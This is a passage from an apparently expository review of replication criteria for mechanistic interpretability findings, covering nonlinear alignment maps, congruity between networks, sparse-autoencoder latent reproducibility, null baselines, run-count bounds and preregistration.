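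Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map between activations and an algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Besides some technical conditions, the proof assumes two things about each layer: different inputs always give different activations, and for every possible output some activation produces it. Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible map can look up the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input and write it into a separate coordinate. The reverse map can then return an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires after researchers swap that value for another, so the map performs the computation they attribute to the network.

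The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues often could in practice. They trained maps on Pythia models for indirect object identification, using an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, models with random weights reached an IIA of 100 percent on held-out test data. A random network cannot do the task, so a perfect IIA alone is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm. In a smaller task about comparing numbers, however, the IIA for one algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every type of map, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

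Restricting the map to rotations avoids the problem, but it would miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between simple maps and accurate ones. Still, their results show that the complexity of the map is informative. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So if two teams both report an IIA of 0.95, but one used a rotation and the other an eight-layer map, they may have found very different things.

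### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare interpretations without writing down an algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Many networks can implement the same interpretation, and nobody can list them all, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample.

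1. Take two networks and find the circuit each one uses for the task.
2. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit. If the circuit is right, the variants still use the same algorithm.
3. Check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other with little error.
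4. Repeat n times and count the total number of cases, s, in which a network was closer to its own variant. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks are indistinguishable, each is closer to its own variant about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

They tested this on a task with a known answer, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected partial similarity.

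On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within one family of models and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. This fits earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply the interpretation to a 2.8-billion-parameter model. But the two families also differ in their training data and in how they split text into tokens, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. A task that both families solve in the same way would be a useful control.

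Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate similarity between activations to equivalence between interpretations. The guarantee weakens as interpretations become more abstract, because an abstract interpretation can be implemented in very different ways. Similar activations would therefore be weak evidence that two networks share an algorithm described only as "combines approximate remainders".

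Congruity also takes the circuits as given, so its result can depend on which of several possible circuits a researcher chose. In the network with two pathways, a researcher who had settled on {A} would feel free to change B. Setting B to 1 would make the output 1 for every input, yet this broken network would count as another implementation of the same algorithm.

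## Replication criteria for different kinds of claim

Whether a second circuit, dictionary or algorithm replicates the first depends on what the first team claimed. No published standard covers all the claims that interpretability researchers make, so the criteria below are a proposal. They draw mostly on existing work and mainly add the choice of which test to use for each claim.

Anyone who reports a finding should state what a replication should reproduce, which changes are harmless, and how large a difference is acceptable.

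### Making a finding testable

One example is the finding that layer 7 of GPT-2 small has a latent for "no longer". A testable version is that a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on this layer from a new seed, has at least an 80 percent chance of containing a latent with nearly the same effect on the network's output when switched off. The latent's position in the dictionary, its scale and the wording of its label may change. The tolerance has two parts, the 80 percent and the meaning of "nearly".

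Song and colleagues' definition of strong consistency already treats order and scale as harmless. For "nearly", Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, offers a usable definition. Li switched off a latent in one SAE for an image model, and separately switched off its matched partner in an SAE with another seed. If δ and δ′ are the resulting changes in the model's output, the error is

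ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12, 41 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners, none of 4,608 pairs did.

By this standard, the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. Suppose two latents fire on the same inputs and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.7. Even if the second latent fires with the ideal strength, the error at the layer itself is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. An error of 0.25 or less requires a cosine of at least 0.87. In one of Li's comparisons, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed the output test. A threshold of 0.7 may be adequate for a rough count of recurring latents, but researchers who want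 to use one latent in place of another need a stricter one.

### Six claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Null baseline | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| This latent exists | Further runs contain a latent with a similar direction, similar activations and a similar effect on the output | Shuffled partners; SAEs with random decoder directions | The latent depends on the run, though a group of latents may carry the same information |
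| These are the model's features | Nearly all latents return across seeds, dictionary sizes and at least one other method, and larger dictionaries add little | Random dictionaries; SAEs for an untrained network | The list is one usable description among several; single entries may still hold |
| This subspace carries the information | A subspace from one run supports a probe on new inputs and matches the subspace from another run; deleting it removes the information | Random subspaces with equal dimension and variance | The information lies elsewhere or is more spread out |
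| This mechanism produces the behaviour | The proposed steps predict the effects of interventions both inside and outside the circuit | Random circuits of equal size; a network with random weights | The network uses other steps, or additional ones, even if the circuit alone can reproduce the behaviour |
| This holds across networks | An alignment map fitted on other inputs carries the effect of an intervention to a separately trained network | Shuffled pairs; a randomly rotated map; untrained networks | The finding is limited to one network, or the map is too restrictive |
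| This feature is absent | Several seeds, several methods and a probe on whole activation vectors all find nothing | Planted features of similar rarity and strength, which the search must find | If the search finds the feature, the claim is false; if it misses planted features, it shows nothing either way |

The row for single latents combines Li's output test with the reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues. The randomly rotated map in the row for other networks comes from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which fitted a linear map between the activations of Pythia models and then rotated it at random. The rotated map was useless for prediction, but CKA did not change because it is calculated from the two sets of activations without using the map. The researchers then made a small change in one model, used the map to carry it over to the other, and compared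 the effects on the two models' outputs. The real map passed this test in all four cases, and every false map failed.

Beating a null baseline is only a first step, because a latent can return reliably and have a label that beats the null even when that label is a poor guide to what the latent does. In the same study, the researchers labelled each SAE latent with the next token on which it was most unusually active. All 16 artificial null latents failed this labelling test. But among the latents that passed, switching the latent off harmed the prediction of its own token more than other predictions in only 45 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent for control latents.

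### Why complete lists and absences need the most evidence

The claim "these are the model's features" is about every latent in the dictionary and everything the dictionary leaves out, so it can fail even when an average barely changes between runs. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries with three seeds on artificial data with known features. The average similarity between the true features and their best matches changed by at most 0.0054 across seeds, but for 55 percent of the features, the seed determined whether the dictionary counted as having recovered them.

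Even if each of 16,384 latents had a 99 percent chance of returning, a new run would be missing about 160 of them. In the most stable SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, only 81 percent of latents returned in nearly every run. Perfect agreement between runs would still not show whether the list is complete or whether its entries divide further, so the test also requires other dictionary sizes and another method.

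By contrast, a single detection refutes a claim of absence, but no number of failed searches can prove one. A search can fail because the dictionary is too small, because the property is rare in the training text, or because several latents represent it together, as dictionary B's three latents did with "French". Repeating the search with new seeds adds little evidence if every run fails for the same reason.

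Researchers who claim that a feature is absent should test the search that failed to find it. They can add known directions to the activations, at the frequency and strength they expect of the real feature, and repeat the whole search without telling the analyst where to look. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses the term "positive acceptance rate" for the share of genuine cases that a test accepts. If the search finds 29 out of 29 planted features, the researchers can be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 90 percent of features like these. A planted direction is probably easier to find than a concept spread along a curve, so the search supports at most a conclusion such as "this layer has no single direction for deception that is active on more than one token in 10,000", not the much stronger claim that "the model has no concept of deception".

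### A protocol

1. Write down the claim, the thresholds and the analysis before looking at the results, and publish a dated copy.
2. Train again from new seeds and confirm that the starting weights differ. Then, as a separate step, change one analytic choice that a competent colleague might have made differently, such as the dictionary's size or the number of active latents.
3. Report agreement on units, on geometry and on interventions together.
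4. Put the null baselines through the same steps, and report each score along with its difference from the null.
5. Calculate the final scores on inputs that played no part in training, matching or choosing thresholds.
6. For each claim, conclude that it returned, that it did not return, that the evidence is undecided, or that the test itself did not work.

Changing the seed and the analytic choice separately shows which one caused a disagreement. The minimum is to change one analytic choice, which should be the one most likely to affect the result. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since Mahale's seven choices for a single circuit gave 15,840 combinations.

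The three kinds of agreement are more informative together than alone. If units disagree but geometry and interventions agree, the runs have probably found different axes for the same space. If directions agree but interventions disagree, the latents may fire on different inputs. If interventions agree but geometry does not, the runs may differ mainly in the variance along each direction, as in the example where CKA fell to 0.02 although each representation determined the other.

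Subtracting the null can make a score look less impressive. On one-latent probing, Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE scored 0.22 above guessing but only 0.03 above an SAE with random decoder directions.

The null also has to be hard to beat. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied neural networks that solve physical equations. They found that shuffling a quantity across points in space and time was useless as a baseline because any smooth quantity beat it easily. They instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and required each result to beat 95 percent of them.

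*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies similar controls to a network that classifies particle jets. Some control SAEs were trained on an untrained copy of the network, and others on shuffled activations, in which each coordinate kept its own distribution but lost its relation to the rest. One group of SAEs trained on the network's real activations had up to 63 percent dead latents and replicated no better than the controls. The researchers stopped relying on those SAEs and used another method for that layer.

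Li's design is a good model for using held-out inputs. Each set of SAEs was trained on 4,000 images. Li used another 500 to predict which pairs would pass and 500 more to run the output test, then repeated the test on 500 new images. The number of passing pairs barely changed, from 304 to 316 in one case and from 1,790 to 1,783 in another.

### How many runs are needed

Suppose a latent has probability p of appearing in a new run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in all of N further runs is pᴺ. A one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 5 percent:

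p = 0.05^(1/N).

The run in which researchers first noticed the latent does not count towards N.

| Further runs, all containing the latent | Lower bound on its reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 0.81 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

Five successes out of five therefore support the claim that a latent returns more often than not, but not that it nearly always returns. Supporting the claim of 80 percent in the "no longer" example would take 14 runs without a miss, or 22 with one miss. Gerasimov and colleagues' 95 comparisons can support much stronger claims. The lower bound is about 0.97 for a latent that appeared in all 95, and about 0.91 for one that appeared in 91, the fewest that they count as stable.

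Requiring a latent to return in every run also rejects many good latents, even with only a few runs. A latent that returns 90 percent of the time has a 41 percent chance of missing at least one of five runs. Instead of calling four out of five a failure, researchers should report the count and the lower bound on the return rate, which is 0.34 in this case.

The bounds apply only to a latent chosen before the further runs. If someone searches a whole dictionary afterwards and reports the latents that returned in every run, many will have done so by chance. Among 16,384 latents that each return half of the time, about 512 would appear in all five further runs. A lower bound that holds for all 16,384 latents at once is only 0.08 after five perfect runs, but rises to 0.87 after 95. Choosing latents with some runs and testing them with others takes fewer runs.

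Researchers can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents they declare real. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that manual labelling, explanation scores and ablation don't do this by themselves. It uses knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the original ones but have no connection of their own to the outcome. A latent has to outperform its imitation to be declared real. The particle-physics study also controls the false discovery rate.

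These numbers apply only to changes in the seed. A latent with a bound of 0.97 might still disappear if someone doubled the dictionary size or used different text. Claims about an average, such as PW-MCC, need far fewer runs.

### A worked example

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B shared 28.9 percent of its latents with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The paper does not report seeds, and it has no second reference SAE or random-dictionary baseline for the shared fraction. Its data can at least partly address four of the six claims.

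| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| This latent exists | undecided | only one comparison for each latent |
| These are the model's features | did not return | 71.1 percent of latents have no strict match |
| This mechanism produces the behaviour | undecided | editing scores are close to the floor and come from few SAEs |
| This holds across networks | returned for the trend, not tested for single latents | the shared fraction rises with data in all three models |

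**Single latents.** A latent found in both SAEs has recurred in the one attempt so far, which gives a lower bound of 0.05 on its probability of recurring. This bound assumes that the two SAEs had independent starting weights, but they may have had the same ones. Latents without a strict match may also recur in other runs.

The negative verdict on the complete list is firmer, because a shared initialization would have raised the agreement and so cannot explain the low figure. But the verdict applies only to this dictionary. The SAE may have had too little data or too few training steps, so the comparison does not show that the network has no unique set of features.

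**Interventions.** The editing test comes closest to evidence about a mechanism, though it doesn't test any particular sequence of steps. Ghosh and colleagues compared the 50-million SAEs with their references in four BatchTopK settings and found no significant difference on seven of eight performance measures, including editing. With only four pairs, this is weak evidence of equality. From the scores they report, a 90 percent confidence interval for the reference's advantage in editing runs from −0.005 to 0.023. The references averaged only 0.10 above the score for doing nothing, so an advantage of 0.023 would be nearly a quarter of that gain. For one-latent probing, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.04. If differences of up to 0.02 count as equal performance, both results are undecided.

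As the data grew from 5 to 50 million vectors, the shared fraction of BatchTopK SAEs rose from 2 to 29 percent on Gemma, from 1 to 18 percent on Qwen3-8B and from 2 to 15 percent on Pythia-160M. ReLU SAEs showed the same trend on all three models. More data may have come with more training steps, so the finding that replicated across models is that longer exposure brings SAEs closer to their reference. The study did not match latents between language models, so it offers no evidence that any particular latent is universal.

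The paper's data do not cover subspaces or absent features. The paper recommends checking reproducibility whenever researchers treat individual latents as scientific objects, and these verdicts support that advice.

### How other proposals compare

Song and colleagues want papers to report consistency between seeds alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and Barez and colleagues recommend something similar. This is the easiest proposal to adopt, and it suits claims about a training method. It does not show whether a particular latent reappears, and a high average may hide rare latents that are unstable. Song and colleagues also note that they varied only the randomness of training, not the data or the underlying model.

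*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* argues that benchmarks should report four things together: reconstruction, decoder similarity relative to a random dictionary, agreement between activations on held-out data, and a check against known features or a practical task. It also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten scores contain less information than ten independent ones. The protocol above borrows heavily from this proposal and adds a rule for turning the scores into a verdict on a particular claim, which matters most when the scores disagree.

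Some interpretability researchers already preregister their thresholds. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's training, recorded every prediction before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read it. Its ledger lists each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and an unscoreable result can never become a pass. The study also set aside three seeds for a later replication, with the models trained but the results left unexamined.

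*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis by when the researchers chose its decision rule. It records a gain of 6.4 percentage points as unclear because the preregistered threshold was 8.25. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), the preregistered test on Gemma gave the opposite of the expected result, and readers can use the public record to check that nobody adjusted the analysis afterwards. Patil and colleagues preregistered five predictions about three equations they had not yet studied, and all five held.

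Setting a threshold in advance does not make a test informative if the result is certain to meet it. McCann set four numerical thresholds for explaining a small bracket-checking network, two of which required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interventions. As McCann acknowledges, the prediction method turned out to be mathematically equivalent to the measurement within a single network, so those two thresholds could not be missed. When the predictions came from one network and the measurements from another, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. Before fixing a threshold, researchers should describe a realistic result that would miss it.

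Tajfar and Tajfar propose certificates, which are proofs that a verdict will survive any change up to a stated size. Suppose a dictionary counts as containing a feature if some latent has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, and the best latent has 0.8. If every latent, scaled to length 1, moves by at most 0.05, that cosine can fall only to 0.75, so the dictionary still counts as containing the feature. This guarantee is stronger than any number of successful reruns, but it works only for small changes. Two latents matched at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 can be 0.77 apart, which is much too far for the guarantee to apply. The certificates held in every test, but they gave no useful guarantee for any feature across seeds, or even between two checkpoints of one training run. They may suit small updates to an existing dictionary better than replication from a new seed.

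### Can authors pick an easy standard?

If the test depends on the claim, authors can choose a claim that is easy to confirm, but an easy test supports only a modest claim. A team that shows equal reconstruction may say that its second SAE reconstructs equally well, but not that it found the same features, because that claim has a different test in the table. A single standard for all claims would misjudge some of them. Under a strict standard, a steering method that works with every seed would fail because its latents differ, and under a lenient one, a catalogue that changes with every run would pass.

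The more serious problem is that authors can test a modest claim and advertise a stronger one in the abstract. They can also choose a generous tolerance. Preregistration helps with the tolerance, but reviewers still have to check the abstract's wording against the test. Reporting all three kinds of agreement helps with both problems, because readers can see the scores that the authors did not rely on. Publishing the error for each latent would also let readers apply their own tolerance. In one of Li's comparisons, 61 percent of pairs passed at an error tolerance of 0.1, 70 percent at 0.25 and 75 percent at 0.5, so the result does not depend much on Li's choice.

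### Is the cost too high?

Five further runs mean training six SAEs instead of one, and Barez and colleagues point out that combining results across seeds takes more compute. For the largest dictionaries, such as the one with 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4, most researchers could not repeat the training even once.

The work required depends on the claim. Repeating a steering experiment with a saved vector needs no new SAE. A claim about one latent needs new runs, but researchers only have to check that one latent in them. Tests that use less compute can also narrow down the candidates. Li found that comparing what two latents add at the edited layer, without running the rest of the model, predicted the outcome of the output test for about 99 percent of pairs. In one pair, however, the error was 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and it stayed above the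 limit on new images. Researchers should still run the full test on the latents a paper names.

An organisation that publishes an SAE for general use could further reduce the training needed by publishing several seeds. Hundreds of later projects could then check their latents across seeds without training anything themselves. This is not possible with Gemma Scope, which has a single seed.

The objection is largely correct for claims that a list of features is complete or that a feature is absent, and few teams could produce the evidence listed in the table. The reasonable response is to make a narrower claim, such as that the search found no deception latent in five dictionaries and would probably have found one as common as the planted examples. An auditor can use that claim, along with its limits, when deciding how far to trust the model.
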